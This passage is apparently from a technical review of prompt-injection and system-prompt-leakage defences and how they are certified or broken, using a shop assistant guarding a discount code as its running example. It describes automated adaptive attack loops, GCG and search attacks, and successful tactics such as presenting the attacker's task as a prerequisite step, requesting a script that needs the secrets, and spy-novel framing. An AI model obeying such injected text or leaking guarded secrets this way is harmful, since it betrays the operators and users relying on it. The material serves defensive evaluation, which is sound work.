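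Joshi and colleagues argue against making deterministic output the standard, partly because a test with one fixed reply per prompt hides rare failures. For example, the message with logits of 4 and 0 passes every test under greedy decoding, but the assistant leaks the code in 1.8% of replies if the shop then runs it at a temperature of 1. This is a good reason to test with the settings that customers will get, but not to avoid repeatable computation, because both LLM-42 and CoRun also work with random sampling from a fixed seed. The shop can run the message with 1,000 different seeds to support a statistical bound on its leak rate, and still replay any leak exactly.

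If the shop uses greedy decoding on a fully repeatable system, $p(u)$ is either 0 or 1 for each message, and a single run shows which. Resending a refused message will therefore fail every time. But adding a space or changing a capital letter makes it a different message, which the earlier test doesn't cover. If the attacker finds a variant that leaks, it will work every time until the shop changes something, a drawback of determinism that Joshi and colleagues also point out.

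## Statistical certificates and what they cover

If the shop sends one attack message to its assistant 1,000 times and never gets the discount code, the leak probability may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large. A statistical certificate gives an upper bound on that probability. It can cover a single message, a distribution of messages, or the wording of a security prompt.

### One message, sampled many times

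Suppose the shop draws $n$ independent replies to a fixed message $u$, and $x$ of them contain the code. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard result from 1934, is the leak probability $\bar p$ at which $x$ or fewer leaks would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k}=\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the shop can claim that $p(u) \le \bar p$ with 95% confidence. If it applied this method to many messages, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them on average.

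When there are no leaks, the sum has only one term, and the bound becomes

$$\bar p = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

For 1,000 clean replies this is $1 - 0.05^{1/1000}$, or about 0.3%. A single leak among the 1,000 would raise it to 0.47%.

The bound gives little assurance if an attacker can retry. 0.3% is the leak probability at which 1,000 replies would all be clean only 5% of the time, so at that rate an attacker who sends the message 1,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the code at least once. To certify a leak probability of at most one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million clean replies to this one message.

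### Searching for rare replies

When no sampled reply leaks, the corresponding lower bound is zero, so the shop can't distinguish a rare leak from an impossible one. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) get a lower bound above zero by searching for harmful replies instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample.

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. If a search of this tree finds some harmful replies, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the total probability of harm. This bound is certain, regardless of how the search found the replies.

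The search favours likely branches whose internal states resemble those of harmful replies. To measure the resemblance, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal states over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages as a search direction. If that direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still correct.

One test compared sampling with a search on a question to Llama 3.2 3B about robbing a bank. The temperature was 0.4, and each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful replies and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 10% for their probability. The search found harmful replies with a total probability of 1.34 in a million, which would disprove a claim that the probability of a harmful reply is at most one in a million.

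Other lower bounds were too small to matter in practice. For a question about explosives put to Microsoft's Phi-4, the search established a probability of at least $2 \times 10^{-14}$ at a temperature of 1, while sampling gave an upper bound of 26%. The upper bound was so loose because the budget allowed only about 12 replies. More samples would lower it, though no realistic number would reveal an event that rare. The lower bounds from the search can refute a safety claim but can't support one.

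### BEAVER

BEAVER is a program that searches the same kind of tree but gives bounds in both directions. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe its steps, which in the shop's case would be:

1. Take the unresolved branch with the highest probability.
2. If it is an unfinished reply, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add a branch for each.
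3. If it is a complete reply, apply the oracle and record whether the reply leaks the code.
4. Repeat until every unresolved branch has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

Let $V$ be the total probability of the complete replies that leak and $S$ that of the complete replies that don't. At any point in the search,

$$V \le p(u) \le 1-S$$

The gap between the two bounds is the probability of everything still unresolved. The table follows a made-up example with a tolerance of 0.03. The first run of the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "Sure" 0.07 and all other openings together 0.03.

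| Branch taken next | Probability | Result | Bounds on the leak probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.90 | splits into a complete refusal (0.75) and "Sorry, but" (0.15) | 0 to 1 |
| Complete refusal | 0.75 | no leak | 0 to 0.25 |
| "Sorry, but" | 0.15 | splits into a complete refusal (0.14) and other text (0.01) | 0 to 0.25 |
| Complete refusal | 0.14 | no leak | 0 to 0.11 |
| "Sure" | 0.07 | splits into a reply with the code (0.05) and other text (0.02) | 0 to 0.11 |
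| Reply with the code | 0.05 | leak | 0.05 to 0.11 |

After four runs of the model, the shop knows for certain that this message leaks the code between 5% and 11% of the time.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from, so any such method has to expand every unfinished branch whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

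BEAVER tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The tasks checked whether a model would reveal email addresses from a leaked corporate archive, write insecure code or produce toxic text. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt. BEAVER certified a prompt as "risky" if the lower bound on the probability of a violation was above 10%, and as "safe" if the upper bound was 10% or less. Otherwise, the prompt remained undecided.

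On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling verifier, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many with about two thirds of the runs. On email addresses, the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

The toxicity figure makes sampling look worse than it is. The sampling verifier in this comparison also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it added up the exact probabilities of the different replies it had drawn. Toxic text comes in so many wordings that these probabilities add up to very little. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson test would do much better. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for at least 78 replies of up to 32 tokens, and if 13 of the 78 were toxic, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a toxic reply is above 10%. For common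 failures, BEAVER's main advantage is therefore that its bounds are certain.

Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, giving both the same budget for each of 50 prompts. In the toxicity test with Gemma 3 12B, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the other method certified 20.

Checking one prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 took under 25 minutes on one high-end GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model.

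### What BEAVER could certify for the shop

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so it can be run on open-weight models or by developers testing their own models. A company that uses a hosted model through an ordinary interface can't run it.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested only very short replies. They stopped replies at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and treated a reply that reached the limit as complete. If the shop used a 32-token limit, BEAVER would count a reply as clean even if it went on to reveal the code after the 32nd token. Raising the limit takes much more computation because the number of branches grows quickly with reply length.

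The 10% threshold is far higher than the shop could accept, and a stricter one would be hard to certify. The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved branch, but there can be thousands of them. With Qwen3-4B on the code task, the unresolved branches had an average total probability of 25% at a tolerance of one in 1,000, and 15% at one in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took 5 to 7 times as many runs of the model. To certify a leak probability of at most one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. This might be feasible if the assistant nearly always gives one of a few fixed refusals, but not if it words every refusal differently.

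The bounds are tighter when the application samples only from likely tokens. Of the 300 code prompts, 144 stayed open when Qwen3-4B sampled from its full distribution at a temperature of 1, but only 9 did at a temperature of 0.7 with strict limits on unlikely tokens.

Models that reason before they answer are harder to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning chains for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER on the answer that follows each chain. With one model, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. BEAVER's certainty therefore applies only to the answer after a particular chain, and any claim about the prompt as a whole is again statistical.

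### From one prompt to a distribution

A certificate for one message doesn't cover the next one. To cover many messages, a tester defines a distribution of prompts, samples from it at random, and uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a confidence interval from the results.

Wadhwa and colleagues did this with their 300 prompts per task. They built each adversarial system prompt from a set of jailbreak personas and randomly inserted sentences meant to pressure the model, which gave between 4,096 and 10,000 possible prompts per task. The table shows a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the share of each distribution that is risky.

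| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 33% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 46% | 90% |

These figures are strong evidence that the models are unsafe on such prompts. The shop would instead want a certificate that puts an upper limit on the risky share, which would mean counting every open prompt as potentially risky. BEAVER certified only 142 of 300 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B, the model with the best toxicity result.

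Choosing the distribution of prompts usually takes more judgement than the statistics. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such distributions. A tester describes the building blocks of a prompt and how they may combine, and the Lumos program draws independent prompts, runs the model and computes the bound. Because the distribution is defined explicitly, others can check or change it.

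In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues drew 50 adversarial prompts for each of ten email addresses and used BEAVER to bound the probability that the model would not disclose a private address. For Qwen3 4B, the certified range averaged 52–76%, so the model disclosed an address at least 24% of the time on average. When they instead sampled a single reply per prompt at the model's default settings, the range was 94–99%. They expected the higher figure because the default settings exclude many replies that the full distribution allows. Both certificates can be correct, so a figure like "94% private" means little without the sampling settings.

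### Certifying the wording of a guardrail prompt

A developer can also use statistical bounds to choose between prompts. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) proposed choosing a prompt by an upper bound on its risk instead of its average score, since a good average can hide very poor replies for some users. The method picks from a list of existing prompts.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, apply this idea to security prompts and have a model write the candidate prompts. Their guardrail is a general-purpose LLM, the judge, whose system prompt tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW for each text it screens. The judge's prompt is itself a template defence, since the judge reads the attacker's text along with its instructions. The program counts any answer other than BLOCK or ALLOW as ALLOW, so an attack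 can also get past the judge by confusing it.

They measure the missed-attack rate, the probability that the judge allows a text that it should block:

$$R(p)=\Pr\big(f(p,x)=\text{ALLOW}\mid x \text{ is an attack}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's prompt and $f(p,x)$ is its verdict on the text $x$. The goal is to let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping $R(p)$ at or below a limit $\alpha$, with 90% confidence. This requires only the judge's verdicts, so it works with hosted models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

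Jawad and colleagues propose two procedures. The simpler one, CPS, splits the labelled examples into three sets, for training, certification and a final test. It then works as follows:

1. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 candidate prompts, each from a different random sample of the training set.
2. The judge screens the certification set with each candidate, and the program computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each missed-attack rate.
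3. The program discards every candidate whose bound is above $\alpha$.
4. From the rest, it picks the one that allows the most harmless texts. If none is left, it returns no prompt.

The second step needs a correction because the program tests 20 prompts at once. If all 20 were too risky and each had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 88% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of prompts, so each too-risky prompt can have at most a 0.5% chance of passing, instead of 10%. The chance that at least one wrongly passes is then at most 10%, even if the results are not independent.

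This makes the test strict when there are few examples. In the smallest prompt-injection dataset, the certification set had 149 attacks. A candidate could miss no more than 5 (3.4%) and still be certified as having a missed-attack rate of at most 10%. With the 903 attacks in the largest dataset, it could miss about 67 (7.4%).

### Improving the prompt during certification

CPS fails if none of its 20 candidates is good enough. CRISP, the other procedure, rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. In each of 20 rounds, a model revises the most useful certified prompt to allow more harmless texts, and the least risky uncertified prompt to block more attacks. The model receives examples only from the training set.

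Repeatedly checking prompts against the same certification set can invalidate the guarantee, because the results can steer the search towards prompts that happen to do well on that set. CRISP uses a method called Guess-and-Check to limit what each check reveals. The program computes a bound from the training set and, if it is above $\alpha$, rejects the prompt without using the certification set. Otherwise, it compares this bound with the one from the certification set. If the training bound is more conservative, the program reports it and reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, it reports a rounded figure with a safety margin, which uses up more of a fixed allowance for error. The search stops when rounding can no longer keep the figure safe.

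The proof works because the certification set affects the search only through these reports. Once the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, one could in principle list every possible series of reports and the prompts each would lead to. The program divides the 10% chance of error among all these possibilities in advance, so the total stays within 10% whichever series occurs.

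### Results on four datasets

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four datasets. Two of them, BIPIA and Deepset, cover attacks on the input, and for the other two, the judge screens an assistant's replies.

| Dataset | What the judge should block | Attacks or leaks for certification | Attacks or leaks in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in documents | 903 | 294 |
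| Deepset | direct injections and jailbreaks | 149 | 55 |
| System-prompt leakage | replies that reveal a confidential system prompt | 140 | 52 |
| Sensitive information | replies that disclose private data | 889 | 306 |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test. CRISP found a prompt for all 12 combinations of judge, input dataset and limit, while CPS found none for four of them. The table shows the BIPIA results with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

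| Judge's prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Short starting prompt | 38% | 93% |
| Best average score (GEPA, an optimiser) | 40% | 95% |
| CRISP, limit of 10% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, limit of 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, limit of 30% | 18% | 89% |

The wording of the prompt clearly matters, but the strictest limit meant blocking more than a fifth of the harmless texts.

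The leakage dataset is closest to the shop's problem, and Jawad and colleagues report results on it only for a limit of 30%. The CPS prompt missed 21% of the leaks and allowed 78% of the harmless replies, while the CRISP prompt missed 8% and allowed 60%. A shop using either prompt would still let some leaks through and withhold many ordinary answers.

To check the guarantee more thoroughly, they randomly split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the splits with a limit of 20%, and in all 50 with a limit of 30%. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. This is good evidence that the statistics work as intended. But every test set came from the same collection of attacks as the certification set, so the results can't show how well the prompts would work against new kinds of attack.

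They also gave an attacker up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers let through at least one version of 80% of the attacks. For CRISP's prompt with a 10% limit, the figure was at most 7%, or two of the 30. That is a large improvement, but with only 30 attacks, the result is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. The same prompt allowed only 58% of harmless texts in the main test. The altered versions came from a list drawn up beforehand, so the attacker never adjusted them to the judge's answers.

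Jawad and colleagues say that their certificate doesn't cover this kind of repeated attack or an adaptive attacker. A change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can also invalidate it. The guarantee applies to a judge that gives only two verdicts and always picks its most likely token.

### When the attacker chooses the message

All these distribution-level certificates assume that future messages come from the distribution the tester sampled, but an attacker can search for messages on which the defence fails.

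Suppose an attack message has six parts, such as an opening, a claimed identity and a language, with ten options for each. Suppose also that one of the million possible combinations always gets the code and the others never do. If the shop tests 3,000 combinations drawn at random, it has a 0.3% chance of including the dangerous one. It will therefore almost certainly find no leaks and certify, with 95% confidence, that the average leak rate is at most 0.1%. The certificate is correct, because the true average is one in a million.

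An attacker who tried the combinations in random order would need about 500,000 messages on average. But if the refusals become less firm whenever one of the six parts is right, the attacker can work on one part at a time and needs at most 60 messages. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on how much the replies reveal, which the average leak rate doesn't measure.

Zollo and colleagues extended their bounds to allow for changes in the distribution, and such methods can help if the change is moderate. Suppose no message is more than $c$ times as likely in the new distribution $D'$ as in the old one, $D$. Then

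$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D'}[\,p(u)\,] \le c\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}[\,p(u)\,]$$

If no message becomes more than three times as common as in $D$, a certified leak rate of 0.1% rises to at most 0.3%. But an attacker who sends only the dangerous combination makes it a million times as common, which puts the bound far above 100%. If $D$ never contained the attacker's message, no value of $c$ is large enough.

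A tester can build some adaptation by the attacker into the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues show how to write a Lumos program for conversations in which the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. The resulting certificate covers an adaptive attacker only if the attacker follows that rule.

### Known attacks and recertification

Defenders can reply that many real attackers reuse messages that have worked elsewhere. If the shop collects recent attacks and certifies its guardrail on a random sample of them, it learns how much of that traffic the guardrail stops. When the attacks change, it can certify a new prompt. Jawad and colleagues point out that a developer can rerun their search for a new policy or risk limit without retraining a model. Chaudhary and colleagues make a similar case for editing a Lumos program as threats develop. Jawad and colleagues also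 present certified prompts as one layer of defence, alongside monitoring for new attacks.

This is a good reason to use certificates for known attacks, and renewing one can take fairly few examples. With 20 candidate prompts and 90% confidence, CPS needs at least 51 examples of a new attack to certify a missed-attack rate of 10%, and at least 528 for a rate of 1%. These minimums are enough only if some candidate misses none of the examples. Each renewal needs a new random sample. If the shop rewrites its prompt after looking at the attacks the old one missed, then tests the new one on the same examples, the bound no longer holds.

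However, the shop can only collect examples of attacks it has noticed. Its records are most likely to be missing the attacks that got past its guardrail, unless it also checks a random sample of the messages the guardrail allowed. If the shop combines a new attack with thousands of old ones in a single certification set, a prompt could miss every example of the new attack and still stay within the limit. The shop would have to certify the new attack separately, and until it has enough examples to do that, the old certificate doesn't show how well the guardrail stops the new attack.

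## Automated attacks on template defences

An attacker need not wait for someone else to invent a new attack. A program can write messages to the shop's assistant, read the replies and use them to write better messages. Nasr and colleagues describe most such programs as a loop of four steps, which would work like this against the shop:

1. Propose a few messages that might get the discount code.
2. Score each message by sending it and rating how close the reply comes to a leak.
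3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Revise them in light of the replies and go back to the first step.

A tester with a static test set chooses every message before the test starts. In an adaptive attack, each message depends on the results so far:

$$u_{k+1} \sim A(\,\cdot \mid u_1, r_1, \dots, u_k, r_k)$$

Here $A$ is the attacking program and $r_i$ is the information it got from sending message $u_i$. The messages aren't independent draws from one distribution, so a tester can't turn the results into a statistical certificate.

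The loop works only if some failed attempts score higher than others. If the only possible scores are "leak" and "no leak", every message scores zero until the first success, and the loop becomes a random search, as Nasr and colleagues point out. Their program therefore has a second model read each reply and rate it from 1 to 10. But a finer score can also be misleading. In a test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score only because language models tend to echo repeated text, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

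They automated the loop in three ways, which need different kinds of access:

- **Gradient attacks** need the model's weights. The standard one, GCG, calculates which token replacements would make the forbidden reply more likely. In its original form it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write an ending of 20 tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains the attacking model itself. The model makes five attempts in a row at the same target, in 32 separate sessions, and training then strengthens whatever scored well. Against RPO, the score depended partly on how probable the target model found the forbidden reply, so the attacker also needed its token probabilities.
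- **Search** needs only the target's visible output. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time. The program keeps strong messages of different lengths and styles so that it doesn't settle on one idea too early, and it gives up after 800 queries.

### Spotlighting, sandwiching and RPO

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and sandwiching on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office tasks and one tool result contains the attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, such as sending an email. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the benchmark's standard static attack succeeded, then the share for the search attack.

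| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

They summarise these results in the main text as a rise from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist injections. The static attack succeeded against it only 5% of the time even without a template defence, so the low figure is mostly due to that training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already got past Spotlighting in 28% of scenarios. The template defences also hardly slowed the search. Against Gemini, the median successful search needed 13 queries with no defence and 14 with either Spotlighting or sandwiching.

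Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, but GPT-5 Mini is an exception. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, or from about 60 scenarios to 38, which is more than chance would easily explain. They expect that a larger budget would raise the rate, and they may well be right, since the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs. The success rate depended more on the model than on the template.

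Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Sandwiching does little against these attacks because it reminds the model of the user's task, which the model can still pursue while following the attacker's instructions. Marking the text as data doesn't help much either, because the agent is supposed to use facts it finds in the data, and the attacker has supplied a false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about false claims of authority is based on the same difficulty.

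RPO was tested differently, on harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of them and the gradient attack on 96%. One successful message asked for the forbidden material as background for a spy novel.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages across defences. They followed the evaluation in each defence's original paper, so the models, attacks and measures of success differ. The 98% for RPO is a share of harmful requests to a chatbot, while the 99% for Spotlighting is a share of office tasks in which an agent obeyed a hidden instruction.

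They also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power who knows how the system works. They ask whether such an attacker can break a defence, not how much effort that takes. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can defeat in a day lacks the computational security that cryptography provides. A defence that takes thousands of messages to break might still be useful to a shop, which can block a customer who sends that many. But an attacker who knows the template and has access to the same model can search for a working message on a private copy and send the shop only that message.

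Nasr and colleagues left out designs with a fixed plan of tool calls, such as CaMeL, because in most of their scenarios no injected text could make such an agent take the attacker's action.

### The human attackers

The study also included an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for a tool result, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. The organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was in place. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. These totals depend on how many people tried and how often, so the lower number doesn't show that sandwiching is stronger.

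For each defence, the organisers ran one combination of user task and attacker task on six models, with and without the defence. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions rose from 29% to 44% on Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 11% to 3% on Grok 4. The share rose on four of the six models with Spotlighting and on three with sandwiching.

The success rate per submission depends on how people played the game as well as how strong the defence was, so it does not show that the defences help attackers. The scoring rewarded short attacks, and each challenge had a $200 prize for the shortest, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Others may have submitted the same text repeatedly.

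At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people made independent attempts and the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the program did.

### Two more comparisons

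*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on smaller models. It tested an undefended model and seven defences, including Spotlighting and sandwiching, and took the most successful attack of each type against each. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

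The choice of test cases may explain part of the gap. To save computation, He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. Even a static attack might do better on cases chosen for their vulnerability. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

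An attack adapted to one defence is still a static attack on the others. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a filter for outside documents, includes an attack designed to get past that filter by planting two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. On Llama 3.1 70B, this attack succeeded 61% of the time against a prompt with a written reminder, 80% against one with more general security instructions, and only 16% against sandwiching, or 40% with longer documents. The sandwiching results are weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker trying to beat it. Nasr and colleagues' search beat sandwiching in every scenario on a Llama model of the same size, though in a different benchmark.

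### Nine configurations and three secrets

Most of these experiments concern instructions hidden in documents. The shop's problem is closer to the one Deep and colleagues studied in April 2026, where the attacker is the user and the secrets are in the system prompt. They tested nine configurations: no defence, security rules, input screening, delimiters, declared priority levels, an output filter, sandwiching, all six defences combined, and all except the output filter.

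Deep and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the attacker and the assistant, with its built-in safety filters turned off. In each round, the attacker sent ten messages, and the program kept the five best for the next round. The attacker then rewrote those five, wrote others based on patterns in the refusals, and tried little-used or unused strategies from a library of more than 40. A reply scored 0.30 for each of the three secrets it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. The researchers counted a defence as broken when a reply scored 0.9 or more, and otherwise stopped after 500 rounds.

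| Defence | Round in which it broke | Messages sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening (pattern rules and an LLM classifier) | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules | 49 | 490 |
| Delimiters | 84 | 840 |
| Declared priority levels | 247 | 2,470 |
| Sandwiching | 277 | 2,770 |

The leak scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round. One type of attack that worked was to ask for help with a task that needed the secrets as input, such as writing a script to check whether the program had redacted them properly. A short test would have missed these leaks, because after 25 rounds sandwiching had a leak rate of 0.4% and its worst leak scored 0.05, which is a single copied phrase.

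The order of the defences in the table is weak evidence about which is stronger, because each figure comes from a single campaign. If security rules and sandwiching were equally strong, with the same constant chance of breaking in every round, one would still last at least 5.7 times as long as the other, as in the table, in about 30% of such comparisons. A constant chance is a simplification, since the attacker learns as it goes, but ranking the defences would require repeated campaigns.

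The study's authors have a commercial interest in its findings. The abstract advises companies to restrict sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like those of the authors' company, Swept AI, have verified the systems' defences. This is a reason to check the details, though the failures agree with those that Nasr and colleagues found. One passage states that the attacker achieved complete disclosure in all nine configurations, which contradicts the study's result for the output filter.

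Deep and colleagues tested other models only without a defence. GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, with a reply that contained all three secrets. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude's greater resistance. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may also have been worse at attacking or more likely to refuse to attack. Running the same attacker against all the models would show whether Claude is more resistant.

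### The output filter and the value of layers

Deep and colleagues tested the output filter in three runs of 500 rounds each, and the combination of all defences in three more. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks across the six runs. But each run had 5,000 attacks, for a total of 30,000, so the figure of 15,000 must either cover only one of the two configurations or be a mistake.

The filter and the scoring program use the same substring matching, which hid any disguised leaks and, more importantly, weakened the attacker. The filter removed everything that could earn points, so every message scored zero and the scores didn't distinguish promising attacks from hopeless ones. Points for disguised leaks would have given the attacker an incentive to ask for them and a way to improve. The test therefore doesn't show that the filter can withstand an attacker who is trying to get around it.

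A better test would have the attacking program output the secret at the end of the campaign and compare its answer with the real one. This would detect a secret leaked in any disguise the attacker could undo, or pieced together from many small hints. If the shop's code was MAPLE followed by four random digits, an attacker given only that format would have a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

The filter is still worth having because it stops every exact copy of the code, whatever the model does. None of the prompt wordings did this.

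The study's ninth configuration, which combined every layer except the output filter, provides some evidence for combining defences. It let 23 of 5,000 attacks through, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret is worth 0.30, so only fragments such as the assistant's name or a few phrases had leaked. Each of these layers had broken within 2,770 attacks when used alone. However, this was again only one campaign. If the combination were no stronger than sandwiching alone, and sandwiching lasted 277 rounds on average, the combination would still have about a one in six chance of surviving 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues did not measure how many ordinary requests the combined defences rejected.

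Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, got a similar result with input filters. One of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but caught none after he rewrote them using knowledge of how it worked. In a separate test, a set of attacks all evaded another detector but failed against his full set of detectors. He had written those attacks to beat only one detector, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted them all.

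### Randomised separators

A developer can respond to attacks on fixed wording by changing the wording for every request. Wang and colleagues' method, Polymorphic Prompt, does this with random delimiters. They wrote 100 pairs of delimiters by hand, kept the 20 that best resisted a set of strong attacks, and had a model write variations until they had 84 good pairs. Long delimiters with labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, and emoji worked badly.

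Wang and colleagues then collected 1,200 attacks of 12 known types and ran each one five times on four models. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3.3 70B. In another test on GPT-3.5, they kept the list of separators the same but varied the instructions around them, using five styles of system prompt. The success rate ranged from 21% to 95%. The 1.83% comes from combining the best of those five styles with the best separators.

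Wang and colleagues present the method as a protection against adaptive attackers but leave tests with such attackers to future work. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, the follow-up by Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), addresses one weakness such attackers might exploit. If the model reveals a separator, an attacker can reuse it when the program next picks the same pair. Dorzhiev and Liu therefore generate a new pair for every request, with 96 effectively random bits in each marker, so an attacker can't guess it in advance.

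The comparison between the fixed list and the new separators used 16 attack texts. The most successful text replaced letters with digits to disguise its words and added a note of urgency. On Llama 3.3 70B, it worked in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against the new separators. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

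The attack worked 38% of the time on both models even with separators that nobody could guess. The improvement on Llama may have occurred because the model treats the new separators more like a boundary. Their unpredictability probably doesn't explain it, because the attack was a fixed text that made no use of the old or new separators.

A low average success rate for a category of attacks can hide one that often works, and an attacker would naturally choose that one. In the original test on Llama 3.3 70B, attacks that split their instruction into pieces succeeded 1.6% of the time. In the follow-up, Dorzhiev and Liu took one of these attacks from the original collection, and it beat the fixed list in 26 of 30 attempts on the same model. The two studies judged success differently, which may account for some of the gap.

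The model repeated its boundary markers every time an attack told it to, even with the new separators. The leaked markers would be useless for the next request, so the damage is small. Dorzhiev and Liu's attacks were all fixed texts, so Polymorphic Prompt still lacks a test against an attacker that revises its messages.

### DefensiveTokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, replace wording with something that no one can type. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it processes the text. They add five new tokens at the start of the input and use gradient descent to find embeddings that make the model ignore instructions in the data, without changing the model itself. The resulting input is

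$$[\,d_1, \dots, d_5;\; T(u)\,]$$

where $d_1$ to $d_5$ are the new embeddings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers in an ordinary token's embedding have absolute values that add up to 34 on average. For the new tokens the total is 4,332, so the model receives an input far outside anything that ordinary text could produce. Finding the embeddings requires the model's weights, so the model's provider has to create them, and a developer can then decide whether to use them.

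The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark of 31,000 injections not tailored to the defence, the average success rate was 0.24%, compared with more than 11% for the prompt-based alternatives. Chen, Wang and colleagues also ran the GCG attack with full knowledge of the new embeddings. The attack aimed to make the model print a particular word, and the table shows the share of 208 test cases in which it succeeded.

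| Model | No defence | Written reminder | Sandwiching | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 96.6% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 24.6% |
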